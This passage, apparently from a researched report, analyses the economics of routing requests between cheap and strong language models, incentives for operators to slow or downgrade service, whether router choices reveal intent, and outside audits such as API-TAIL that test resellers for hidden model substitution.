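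The gap would still be 0.111 if the proof were worth 1,000, because a user who keeps trying eventually succeeds and loses only time. This result depends on attempts being independent, as *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) explicitly assumes, so that one failure does not make the next more likely. The subscriber whose second proof had the same error as the first has reason to doubt that assumption. At the opposite extreme, a model that fails once on a task will always fail on it, and a user who knows this stops after one attempt. The user then gets 0.2 from the weak model and 0.7 from the strong one, and this gap of 0.5 grows with the value of the task.

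### When operator and user agree

For a user who keeps trying, the gap is zero when the model with the lower cost per success also has the lower delay per success. In the example, the gap would close if the strong model's cost fell below 0.15 per attempt, because its cost per success would drop below 0.167 and the operator would choose it. The gap would also close if the weak model's delay fell below 0.067 per attempt, because its delay per success would drop below 0.222 and the user would prefer it.

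Users behave differently when a task is worth less to them. The next table keeps the same two models, sets P at 0.1 and varies only *V*. The operator chooses the weak model without escalation in every row.

| Value of the task, *V* | What the user does if the weak model fails | User's gain from the weak model | User's best option | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tries again | 0.667 | Strong, 0.778 | 0.111 |
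| 0.25 | Gives up | −0.025 | Strong, 0.028 | 0.053 |
| 0.2 | Gives up | −0.040 | Strong, −0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | Gives up | −0.070 | Weak, −0.070 | 0 |

Some gains are negative because Mahmood's user always makes a first attempt, even when it isn't worth the wait.

At V = 0.25, only the strong model is worth retrying. Once *P* exceeds 0.292, the operator keeps this user by committing to escalate after about 47% of failures, the lowest rate at which the user will stay. At that rate, the user's net gain is −0.025 whether they stay or give up after the first failure, so the escalation leaves them no better off. No value of *P* makes the operator send this task straight to the strong model.

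At V = 0.2 or below, the user makes one attempt with either model and leaves if it fails. The operator's expected cost is then c + P(1 − p), and the cheapest choice is the model with the highest value of

p − c/P

This is the earlier scoring rule, with the chance of success as the measure of quality and a cost weight λ of 1/P. An operator that loses little when users give up therefore has a reason to set a high λ. When P is 0.1, for example, λ is 10, and the strong model scores higher only if P exceeds 0.417. Even above that threshold, the operator's concern about cancellations does not always help the user. At V = 0.1, the operator would send the task to the strong model though the user would prefer the quick one, a gap of 0.04.

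Moslem and Kelleher warn that cost-driven routing could give worse service to people who write in underrepresented languages or non-standard styles, if small models handle their requests badly. Suppose the weak model's chance of success falls from 0.3 to 0.2 for such a group, while the strong model's stays the same. The weak model's cost-of-pass rises to 0.25, still below the strong model's 0.333, so the operator keeps using it. The user's gain falls to 0.5 and the gap more than doubles, to 0.278. The operator switches to the strong model only when the weak model's chance of success drops below 0.15, so the users who lose most are those for whom it is just above that.

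Moslem and Kelleher add that this can happen without anyone deciding to disadvantage the group. The same is true of the basic example, where staff could tune the router to minimize the cost of each completed task, which sounds sensible, without ever comparing how well the two models serve users.

### Deliberate slowing

Mahmood also considers an operator that deliberately slows its models. If competition fixes the subscription price, the operator cannot charge heavy users more, but slower models can make retrying so tedious that these users give up and stop costing it money. Mahmood describes this as a hidden price increase.

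Return to the task with V = 1 and let P = 0.1. Before any slowing, the user persists with the weak model and the operator pays 0.167 on average. Now suppose the operator raises the weak model's delay from 0.1 to just over 0.3 and the strong model's from 0.2 to just over 0.9. An attempt with either model now costs the user slightly more in waiting than it is worth, so the user makes the first attempt and leaves if it fails. The operator pays 0.05 for that attempt and has a 70% chance of losing 0.1:

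0.05 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.12

The operator saves 0.047 per task. The user's gain drops from 0.667 to about zero, a loss roughly 14 times the operator's saving. The chance that the task ever gets done falls from 100% to 30%.

After a failure, a user who stays will cost the operator another 0.167 on average, which is the weak model's cost-of-pass, while a user who leaves will cost it *P*. The operator wants the user to leave only if *P* is below 0.167, because the saving disappears at that point.

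The operator can bring its cost down to 0.12 by slowing only one of the two models. It can slow the weak model, send every request there and never escalate. Or it can slow the strong model and escalate every failure to it. The user then tries the weak model at its normal speed, gains 0.2 from that attempt, and leaves rather than wait for the strong one. A generous-sounding promise to escalate every failed request can therefore be a way to drive users away.

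### Three remedies

Mahmood suggests three ways to stop deliberate slowing: users could cancel more readily, operators could offer a guarantee, or users could choose the model themselves.

When users cancel more readily, *P* rises. Suppose a subscription is worth 10 in future revenue. *P* is then 0.1 if one abandoned task in 100 leads to a cancellation, and 0.167 if one in 60 does. Once *P* exceeds 0.167, slowing costs the operator more than it saves. But the threat of cancellation doesn't reduce the original gap of 0.111, because the user with the valuable proof never gives up, so *P* never enters the operator's calculation.

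Mahmood does not specify the guarantee. A refund of 0.07 for each abandoned task would raise *P* from 0.1 to 0.17, just enough to remove the incentive to slow down, but it would also tempt users to abandon minor tasks. A guarantee could instead apply to the router, as in *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026), whose method minimizes cost while keeping user satisfaction at a required level with high probability.

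Letting users choose the model is the most direct way to address the routing gap. The user picks the strong model and gains 0.778, while the operator's cost rises to 0.333. But Mahmood's formulas imply that an operator free to change the delays could recover most of that increase. If it slowed the strong model from 0.2 to 0.31, that model's total delay would be 0.344, against 0.333 for the weak one, and the user would choose the weak model. The operator's cost would fall to 0.167 without any user giving up, so the threat of cancellation would not deter it. Free choice of model therefore protects users fully only if the operator also leaves the models' speeds unchanged.

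Some operators have removed users' choice of model. In April 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot Student GPT-5.3-Codex removal from model picker* (2026) that students could reach that model only through automatic selection, which it described as "how we keep the Student plan performant and free". Two months later, GitHub made automatic selection the only option on both its Free and Student plans (*Changes to model selection for Free and Student plans*, 2026). By contrast, in December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching ChatGPT's free users to reasoning and left them to select it.

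### When cheap routing suits the user

A user who wants a quick answer may prefer the weak model, but only if its speed makes up for its failures. In the main example, the weak model takes half as long as the strong model but is a third as likely to succeed, so retries make the user wait longer overall. If its delay were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the user would gain 0.833 from it and prefer it. Being in more of a hurry doesn't by itself make a user prefer the weak model. For a user who minds waiting twice as much, both delays count double, so the strong model's advantage also doubles, to 0.222.

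Some evidence suggests that users care about speed. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examines services that host openly available models and finds that 77.1% of default routing configurations put speed or throughput ahead of the lowest price. But these customers were choosing among companies that host the same model, so they were paying more for speed, not necessarily accepting weaker answers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* report that in January 2026 the company shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question at its two lower settings, having observed that users prefer faster responses. Less thinking also lowers OpenAI's computing costs. Such a change may benefit both the company and its users, but only if the answers remain good enough that users do not have to ask again.

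Users may also accept a weaker model in return for a lower price. In the main example, the strong model would give the user an extra 0.111 but cost the operator an extra 0.167. A user who had to pay that extra 0.167 would choose the weak model. If the operator used 0.14 of the saving to reduce the subscription, the user would be better off than with the strong model at the old price, and the operator would still keep 0.027. So the 0.111 gap does not show that the strong model was the better use of money, and the subscriber's complaint is that the operator kept the saving.

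GitHub passes some of the savings from routing on to its users. According to GitHub's *Copilot CLI auto model selection routes based on task* (2026), it charges for each automatically routed request to its coding assistant at the selected model's rate, and gives paid subscribers a further 10% off. A developer whose request goes to a cheaper model therefore pays less, and can still pick a model by hand. Students on the free plan can't pick a model, but they pay nothing, and many might choose that plan over a paid one if GitHub offered them both.

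A small model is often good enough for the user. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) ran more than 20 small models on about a million real chat messages and reasoning questions. Small models could handle 88.7% of these requests when the best one was chosen for each request, while the best single model averaged 71.4% across four sets of questions. For chat messages, an answer counted if an AI judge rated it at least as good as that of a much larger open model, which is a lower bar than the best commercial models would set. Even so, the results suggest that a large share of everyday requests resemble a task on which the weak model succeeds 90% of the time and the strong one 95%. With the original delays and costs, a user gains 0.889 from the weak model and 0.789 from the strong one, and the operator also prefers the weak one.

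### Subscriptions, hidden policies and missing data

The flat subscription matters more than any other assumption in Mahmood's model. Suppose the user instead pays the operator's cost plus 25% for each attempt. The operator then earns 0.042 on a task completed by the weak model and 0.083 on one completed by the strong model, so it prefers the strong one. The user gains 0.458 after payment from the weak model and 0.361 from the strong one, and so prefers the weak one. Both preferences are the reverse of what they were under the subscription, and the operator now has a reason to route too many requests to the expensive model.

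*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this incentive among competing companies that charge for computing. In its example, a company can answer with 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or with 90% accuracy at $1. It adds a 25% margin and faces a much less efficient rival. A customer who values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents would gain about $1.09 from the cheap mode and $0.55 from the expensive one. Both are better than anything the rival offers, so the company can choose the expensive mode, which quadruples its profit, without losing the customer. In the paper's experiments with open models, such incentives wasted up to 19% of the value the market could produce.

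Many real plans fall between the two arrangements. GitHub's individual plans, for example, now include an allowance of credits, and a subscriber who spends them on an expensive model has fewer left for later. Ads also change the operator's incentives. OpenAI began testing them on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in February 2026. If every answer in the main example carried an ad worth 0.06, the weak model would earn the operator 0.01 per attempt. The operator would no longer want to drive users away, but it would profit from each failure that led to another prompt.

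*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) assumes, without measuring it, that better answers can make ads worth more, which would give an operator that sells ads a reason to serve users well. In its model of a single dominant platform, ad income can pay for useful service to people who would get none from a platform funded by subscriptions alone. But people on middle-priced plans with some ads get lower quality than they would without advertising. This makes those plans less tempting to premium subscribers, so the platform can charge premium subscribers more for the same service. An operator may therefore gain from keeping a cheaper plan mediocre, apart from any savings on computing.

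Mahmood also assumes that users know the routing policy, including how often failures lead to escalation, but admits that real policies are usually hidden. The model therefore probably portrays operators too favorably. The user with the task worth 0.25 stays only because the operator escalates 47% of failures. If that user could not observe the rate, the operator could stop escalating and cut its cost from 0.254 to 0.167 for as long as the user believed it was still escalating at that rate. Users would have to infer the policy gradually from their failed tasks.

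The restriction to two models is less serious than the lack of data, and Mahmood expects the framework to extend to more models. Mahmood does not estimate any company's cost-of-pass or the revenue it loses when a user gives up, which together determine whether slowing the service is profitable. The closest the paper comes to evidence about users is an appendix on how Mahmood used a language model to write the paper. Proof sketches often became useful after 2 to 10 further prompts. Mahmood was patient with them because the results mattered, but grew less patient with some other tasks. The theorems prove that an operator in the position they describe would save money by choosing the weak model or slowing its service, but they are not evidence that any company has done either.

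## Why routing choices alone do not reveal the cause

When a router keeps hard questions on the weak model, its operator may have wanted that, or the router may be underestimating what the strong model would add. Because of the scoring rule, someone who sees only the router's choices often cannot tell which explanation is correct.

With two models, the rule q̂ − λĉ sends a request to the strong model only if

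ĝ > λΔc

Here ĝ is the predicted gain in quality from using the strong model, and Δc is its extra cost. Suppose the strong model would raise the chance of a correct answer to a request by 0.20, at an extra cost of $0.01. One operator sets λ at 10 per dollar, which makes the threshold 0.10, so this operator wants the request sent to the strong model. But its router predicts only 40% of every gain, so it predicts 0.08 and chooses the weak model. Another operator has an accurate router and sets λ at 25 per dollar. The threshold is then 0.25, so this router also chooses the weak model.

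No other request would separate these routers, whatever the extra cost of the strong model. A router that predicts a fraction *k* of the true gain *g* escalates when kg > λΔc, which is the same condition as g > (λ/k)Δc. With λ at 10 and *k* at 0.4, it behaves as if λ were 25. A router with perfect quality predictions and λ at 10 will also behave this way if its price table overstates the strong model's extra cost by a factor of 2.5.

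A constant underestimate is easier to detect. The table shows the true gain that a request needs before each router escalates it.

| Extra cost, Δc | Accurate router, λ = 25 | Router that predicts 40% of each gain, λ = 10 | Router that predicts each gain 0.15 too low, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| $0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $0.001 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| $0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

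As the extra cost approaches zero, the router with the constant error still requires a gain of 0.15 to call the strong model. If the observer knows all the costs, a desire to save money cannot explain this. But if the strong model's capacity is scarce, the operator may count each call as costing $0.015 more than its price. An accurate router with λ = 10 then has a threshold of 10 × (Δc + 0.015), which matches the last column exactly.

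The cause of the router's choices matters to someone who wants to change them, though not to someone who only wants to predict the next one. If the operator with λ at 10 retrained its router to predict gains accurately, the request in the example would go to the strong model, whereas the operator with λ at 25 has no error to correct. Economists have a similar problem with people, whose choices reflect both what they believe and what they want. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) gives the example of an investor who needs to know what a property expert believes about house prices, not just whether the expert will buy a house. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, admitted in a letter that the problem was "serious".

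### Goals, errors and simple explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by its policy (what it does in every situation), its reward function (how much it values each action in each situation) and its planner (the procedure that turns the reward function into the policy). The planner contains all of the agent's competence and mistakes. An observer knows the policy and wants to work out the reward function.

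A theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the same policy. A router's choices are therefore compatible with the aim of giving the best answers, the cheapest answers or even the worst answers, as long as the observer may assume whatever errors are needed to explain them.

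The theorem assumes that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so more examples of the agent's behavior cannot help. It also puts no restriction on the planner, so it allows any pattern of error, however bizarre.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a router's choices does not rule out bizarre errors. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. By that measure, some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the agent values nothing and follows its policy mechanically, or that it values doing exactly what it does and does it perfectly. Any explanation can also be reversed with hardly any increase in length. For example, a router that skillfully maximizes quality minus cost makes the same choices as one that tries to minimize it but gets every comparison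 backwards. These results require a programming language in which operations like adding a minus sign are short, since one could design a language that makes a favored explanation short.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of human behavior is longer than the absurd ones. Their main support is that human biases are complicated, but the sensible explanation could be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behavior. The conjecture also may not hold for a router, which is far simpler than a person. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity cannot rule out the reversed explanation.

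Identifying the cause requires assumptions about the goal or the planner that do not come from the observed behavior. The example of the two routers assumes that each router follows the scoring rule and that its predictions are proportional to the truth, which reduces the ambiguity from every possible goal to the single ratio λ/*k*. Knowing either λ or *k* would then be enough to identify the cause. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) applies the same strategy to people. It allows for false beliefs and one form of impatience, then calculates the probability of each combination of preferences and errors given a person's actions. A few actions often leave several combinations plausible.

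Looking inside the agent can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that his hand is better. She calls either way, but reading the steps that led to the call would reveal her aim. This works only if the labels in her program mean what they seem to mean. In a router's code, for example, a variable called "quality" might hold a measure of popularity.

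### Errors that no cost weight can explain

An observer who knows a little more can detect some mistakes from choices. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, studied New York judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. A judge who detains many low-risk defendants may be overestimating the risk that they will miss their court dates, or may mind missed court dates more than other judges do. Rambachan shows that we cannot identify a mistake from choices if every characteristic of a defendant might affect the judge's preferences, or if we know nothing about how the detained defendants would have behaved.

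Rambachan therefore assumed that some characteristics, such as a record of missed court dates, affect a judge's estimate of the risk but not how much the judge minds it. Because courts assign judges to cases almost at random, Rambachan could calculate an upper limit on how often detained defendants would have missed court if released. Some judges detained one group of defendants but released another group that missed court more often than the upper limit for the detained group. No consistent preference could explain these decisions. At least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes of this kind.

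The missing outcomes are easier to obtain for a router, because anyone with access to both models can run them on the same requests. Suppose two groups of questions differ only in their wording, and using the strong model adds the same cost for both. The strong model raises the chance of success by 0.30 in one group and 0.05 in the other. If the router escalates only the group with the smaller gain, it makes an error whatever the value of λ, unless the operator has some reason to care about wording. The extra costs must match because a cost-cutting router may reasonably prefer a small gain at low cost to a large gain at high cost. Even with matched costs, the router that predicts 40% of every gain would pass this test, since it ranks requests correctly.

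### Evidence that can separate the causes

Four kinds of further evidence can help identify the cause. From weakest to strongest, they are who gains from the error, how routing changes with load and price, whether the operator corrects the fault once told, and what the operator's internal records contain.

On a flat subscription, an operator saves money when its router underuses the strong model. If a router instead wastes the operator's money, as those in *When LLM Routers Overpay* do by overusing the strongest model, cost-cutting is a poor explanation. Saving money is much weaker evidence for deliberate cost-cutting, because staff are less likely to catch accidental faults that save money. For example, if half of 100 accidental faults waste money and half save it, and staff who watch the bills catch 90% of the wasteful ones but only 30% of the others, 40 faults remain, of which 35 save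 money. Even if every deliberate cost-cutting policy saves money, learning that a particular router does so would then raise the odds that its policy is deliberate by only about 14%. Treating savings as proof of intent would wrongly classify the routers that collapsed onto the smallest model as deliberate cost-cutters.

A more informative test keeps the requests fixed and changes a model's price. *MeterRouter* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) did this with a router that assembles small teams of models within a budget for each question. At a tenth of its usual price, one model was the router's first choice for 92.1% of the questions. The share fell to 23.2% at the usual price and to zero at ten times that price. A response like this shows that cost affects the decision, which rules out a router that only repeats its most common training label. It doesn't show whose money the router is saving.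 In *MeterRouter* the caller sets the budget, so the router may be saving the user's money rather than the operator's. The test also can't distinguish the two routers in the opening example, because they respond to price in exactly the same way.

Changes in load are harder to interpret, because moving requests away from a busy model can benefit users as a group. Guo, Jasin and Lin (2026), in *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification*, analyze routers that take this into account. Under their standard assumptions about queues, a model that can handle 10 requests a minute and receives 9 takes an average of one minute to answer each request, including time in the queue. A slight increase in traffic adds about 10 minutes of total delay per extra request, only one of which falls on its sender. If the router diverts one of the nine requests each minute, the average time for the rest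 falls to half a minute. In Guo and colleagues' experiments with specialized models, allowing for congestion cut a combined measure of errors, fees and delay by 5.8% on average. *HW-Router* (2026) describes a similar practice as ordinary engineering. Its router monitors queues and memory use to meet targets for response time.

A malfunction can also follow a change in load. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a fault that initially misrouted 0.8% of requests made to Claude Sonnet 4. The share reached 16% after Anthropic changed how it balanced load among its servers. An outsider who noticed the timing might have concluded that Anthropic was lowering quality to handle demand, but the company attributed the problem to bugs and said it never does that.

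An operator's response to a fault is better evidence of its intention. If it promptly makes a repair that raises its own costs, it probably did not want the original result. But companies also reverse deliberate decisions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces complaints about its coding assistant to three changes. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons, mainly to reduce delays. It restored the higher setting on April 7 after complaints and called the change "the wrong tradeoff". On March 26, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and it fixed this on April 10. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse, and it withdrew the instruction four days later. Each time, users saw a less capable assistant and then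 a correction, although two of the changes were deliberate and the other was a bug.

The motive for lowering the reasoning setting was also disputed. Fortune (2026) reported that the head of Claude Code, Boris Cherny, attributed it to feedback that the model was using too many tokens (the units of text in which providers measure usage). Some users suspected a shortage of computing power. Each explanation fits a lower setting followed by a reversal, so a correction shows that the operator no longer wants an outcome, but not why it arose.

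Internal records are the best evidence because they can supply numbers that the router's choices don't reveal. If λ is set to 10 and the operator's logs show average predicted gains of 0.08 on requests where testing finds gains of 0.20, the router is underestimating the gains. If λ is 25 and the predictions are accurate, the setting explains the choices. Records of the launch criteria, which a router had to meet before release, can then show whether managers understood and accepted the loss of quality.

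A high λ in the records can still wrongly suggest that the operator meant to cut costs. Suppose an early version of a router predicted 2.5 times the true gain, so engineers who wanted an effective weight of 10 set λ to 25. If they later retrained the router to predict gains accurately but forgot to reset λ, the records would suggest a harsh policy that nobody had chosen. If staff instead adjusted λ until average spending met a budget, they would have unknowingly canceled out any proportional error in the router's predictions. The budget would then be better evidence of their intention than λ.

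Launch criteria can also mislead. If a router may launch as long as average accuracy falls by no more than one percentage point, then a router that lowers accuracy by 40 points on 2% of requests and leaves the rest unchanged would pass, because the average loss is 0.8 points. Whether managers accepted that outcome depends on whether they knew the loss was concentrated in those requests.

### Why losing to a random router suggests incompetence

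A router that cuts costs competently should still get good value from what it spends. Wang and colleagues found that commercial routers did poorly when compared with a random router at matched cost, so their results suggest incompetence more than deliberate cost-cutting.

An accurate router sends each request to the model with the highest score, which is quality minus λ times cost, so no other way of assigning the same models can have a higher average score. A random router that spent the same amount and got more answers right would have a higher average score, so this cannot happen, however large λ is. Raising λ makes the accurate router spend less and get fewer answers right, but it still gets at least as many right as a random router with the same smaller budget.

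For example, suppose a weak model gets 60% of questions right at a cost of $2 per thousand questions, and a strong one gets 80% right at $22. A random router that uses each model half the time gets 70% right for $12. If a trained router also spends $12 but gets only 66% right, its operator could have had the same accuracy for $8 by sending a random 30% of questions to the strong model. An operator trying to save money would have no reason to want the trained router.

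The inference requires that both routers have the same models available and that the observer measures cost as the operator does. Wang and colleagues used OpenRouter's prices, which may differ from what an operator pays to run a model on its own hardware. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) examines more than 15 calculators for such costs and finds that none calculates how heavily the hardware will be used, although load affects the actual cost most. If an operator's strong model has idle servers, using it costs little extra, so the operator's router might look wasteful at list prices while making good use of spare capacity. A router may also score lower on ordinary accuracy because its operator wants the hardest questions to go to the best model.

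A router that does at least as well as a random router at the same cost may still be misaligned. The router that predicts every gain at 40% of its true size does exactly as well as an accurate router with λ at 25, so it would never do worse than a random router at the same cost. Comparing a router with a random one detects errors in which requests it escalates, but not an error that makes it escalate too few requests while still choosing the right ones.

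### Profitable bugs and other mixed cases

Some of a router's choices can result from its operator's policy and others from its own error. Suppose an operator sets λ at 15 and its router predicts 60% of every gain, which again gives an effective weight of 25. At an extra cost of $0.01, the operator wants to escalate any request with a gain above 0.15, but the router escalates only those with a gain above 0.25. A request with a gain of 0.12 stays on the weak model because of the operator's policy, while one with a gain of 0.20 stays there because of the router's error.

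The cause can also change while the choices stay the same. For example, a faulty update in March might keep 200,000 requests a day on the weak model when the operator wanted them escalated, saving the operator $2,000 a day. The router is misaligned while nobody at the company knows about the fault. In April an engineer finds the cause and shows that a repair works, but managers decide to keep the savings. From then on, the router cuts costs as its operator intends. Its choices are the same in both months, so no analysis of them could detect the change. The evidence would be in the engineer's report and the managers' reply.

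Often the company makes no such decision, and the fault stays on a list of things to repair. Delay alone is weak evidence that the company welcomes the fault. There may be no good repair, as with the collapsed router whose retraining mostly replaced one kind of error with another. The cause may also be hard to find. Anthropic took more than a week to trace the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce.

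A fairer test would compare how quickly the company repairs faults that save it money with how quickly it repairs equally difficult ones that cost it money. If it takes a week to fix a fault that wastes $2,000 a day but six months to fix one that saves $2,000 a day, the difference suggests that the savings influenced its priorities. However, the company may have noticed the first fault sooner, because wasted money appears on its own bills, while a fault that saves money by lowering quality may be visible only to users. The test should therefore measure repair time from the day the company understood each fault rather than the day the fault began.

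## What outside tests of AI services can and cannot establish

People outside a company can rarely see its logs or launch criteria, but they can test for model substitution, in which a service answers with a different model from the one it names to the user. Most of these tests target companies that resell access to other firms' models.

The obvious test is to ask the model what it is. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models such questions 500 times each. The models gave a family name and a developer, such as "Gemma" and "Google DeepMind", but answered correctly less than 5% of the time when asked about their size or whether they were compressed. The test therefore cannot distinguish a large model from a smaller one in the same family. It is also easy to defeat. When Cai and colleagues added a hidden instruction telling models from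 Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were Meta's Llama, the models generally identified themselves as Llama. A wrong name is weak evidence too, because models often get facts about themselves wrong without any such instruction.

The model name that a service attaches to each answer has the same weakness, because the operator controls it. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping these labels as evidence without assuming they are correct.

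### Comparing two sources of text

A more serious test compares the service's answers with answers known to come from the named model. The auditor gets these from the developer's official service or, if the model's weights are public, from a private copy. Models choose their words partly at random, so even an honest service will rarely give the same answer twice. The auditor therefore has to compare probabilities. In Cai and colleagues' definition, a service is honest if, for every request *x* and possible answer *y*,

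P_service(y | x) = P_named model(y | x)

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a service is running the model it names by sending very simple questions, such as asking for a random number from a list. Models choose some numbers more often than others, and those numbers differ between models. If the named model picks 7 in 60% of its answers, we expect about 30 sevens in 50 requests, and a service that returns only 15 is more than four standard deviations below that. The full test uses five questions and 250 requests, and costs less than five US cents.

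Cai and colleagues examined how a dishonest operator might defeat such comparisons. The operator could use a compressed copy of the named model, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision and is cheaper to run. It could randomly mix a cheaper model's answers with genuine ones, or send only well-known test questions to the genuine model. It could also withhold technical data that would help an auditor.

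Each of the detection methods they tried failed against at least one of these tactics:

- *Text classifiers* learn a model's writing style. Earlier work had used them to tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but on compressed copies Cai and colleagues' classifiers were right about half the time, no better than a coin toss.
- *Benchmark scores* hardly change with compression. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test and its compressed copy 77.8%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the compressed copy actually scored higher. An operator that recognizes the questions can also pass with the genuine model.
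- *Statistical comparison of answers* could detect compressed copies of some larger models when they wrote every answer. When they wrote only 20% of the answers, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest one.
- *Exact matching* with randomness switched off failed even without any cheating. Over 100 requests, none of the answers from commercial services exactly matched those of a local copy, probably because of differences in hardware and software.
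- *Token probabilities*, the model's own estimates of how likely each word or word fragment was, gave the strongest signal. But they also vary with hardware and software, the auditor needs the model's weights to check them, and the operator can refuse to supply them.

### API-TAIL, step by step

Exact matching fails because honest services do not all produce the same text from the same model. Operators choose a temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. They may also penalize repetition, exclude very unlikely words or add a hidden instruction, and they usually don't document these choices. An auditor who compares a service with one standard setup may therefore wrongly conclude that the operator has substituted another model.

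Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, allow for such choices. Their method needs the named model's weights, but from the service it needs only one text answer per request. It runs each answer through a private copy of the model and measures how surprising the copy finds it. The surprise of a single token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the copy gave it. The method adds up the surprise over the whole answer, subtracts the total expected if the copy had written the answer itself, and divides by the standard deviation:

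z = (observed surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

If a model writes a 30-token answer by choosing between two options for each token, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, we expect it to choose the less likely option three times. An answer with exactly three such choices has a z of 0, and one with eight has a z of 3.04.

If an honest operator has raised the temperature, all its answers will look somewhat surprising. API-TAIL therefore finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch sum as close to zero as possible, and rescores the answers at that temperature. If a substitute model wrote only some of the answers, a few should still stand out, so the method counts those with a z above 3.

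API-TAIL then needs a threshold for the number of answers that stand out. Mei and colleagues ran their own copy of the model under 16 to 19 legitimate setups, found the count that each setup exceeded in no more than 5% of simulated audits, and used the highest of these counts. For short answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 7 out of 200, so API-TAIL flags a service when 8 or more answers stand out. When Mei and colleagues set the threshold without the setups that used repetition penalties, API-TAIL flagged the developer's own service in 26.9% of audits.

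Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 apparently honest endpoints (points of access to a model) serving Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma 4 31B. The highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint was 6.9%. They had judged honesty from the operators' documentation and a short check of whether each endpoint obeyed the temperature setting, so they could not be certain which model each one ran.

The substitution results come from simulated mixtures, not from services caught substituting models. Mei and colleagues made the mixtures by replacing 10% of the named model's answers with real answers from other models. With 200 requests, API-TAIL detected at least 69% of the mixtures in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and answer length. The table shows the share detected when the named model was Qwen3.8-27B.

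| Substitute for 10% of answers | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, hosted by another company | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, on the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |

The previous release is the hardest substitute to detect because most of its answers look typical of the newer model. On long answers from the developer's platform, API-TAIL detected at most 7% of mixtures, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced.

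A flag does not prove that a service substituted another model. API-TAIL flagged one endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones, but that endpoint discloses that it adds its own hidden instruction, which could explain the flags.

The number of requests an audit needs depends on how often a substitute model produces a recognizable answer. Suppose a substitute writes 10% of the answers, and half of those are unlike anything the named model produces. Each request then has a 5% chance of exposing the substitute, so an auditor needs 59 requests for a 95% chance of detecting it. Halving the substitute's share of answers roughly doubles the number of requests needed, but can quadruple it if the named model sometimes produces similar answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) found that the number roughly doubled for many pairs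 of commercial models. For a typical pair, about 32 requests were enough at 10% substitution and 64 at 5%. Some closely related models were much harder to tell apart.

### Audits of live services

In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues audited three unofficial resellers that offer leading models in places where the developers do not sell them. Between September and December 2025, 11 of the 24 endpoints they tested failed a fingerprint test called LLMmap, which compares answers to prepared questions with those of known models. Some of the 11 appeared to run much cheaper models. For example, one sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But four most closely matched a newer or larger relative of the named model, which is hard to explain as a way to cut computing costs.

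The 45.8% figure may be too high. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that LLMmap raised false alarms in 19 of 30 trials that varied harmless settings such as the hidden instruction and the temperature. However, LLMmap wrongly flagged only 3% of honest services in Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' own trials with known models.

Fang and colleagues' own test uses questions about obscure facts that the named model answers consistently, often with the same wrong number each time. It raised no false alarms in the same 30 trials. They used it on 28 endpoints across six resale platforms and flagged seven (25%), six of which were sold as Claude models. At the test's 5% significance level, chance would produce at most about 1.4 flags on average, so most of the seven probably reflect a real difference. Fang and colleagues caution that finding the cause of a difference would take further evidence.

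Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten resale services in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. Their classifier recognized 97% of answers from OpenAI's official GPT-5 service as GPT-5. Among resellers offering GPT-5, that share ranged from 13% to 97%. The audits cover different services, chosen for popularity or availability, so we cannot use their rates to estimate how common substitution is across the market.

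Small differences between services are normal. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared companies hosting the same open model and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to compression and variation in computing software. *Ventor-QTest* argues more generally that text alone cannot show which part of a service changed or whether anyone intended the change.

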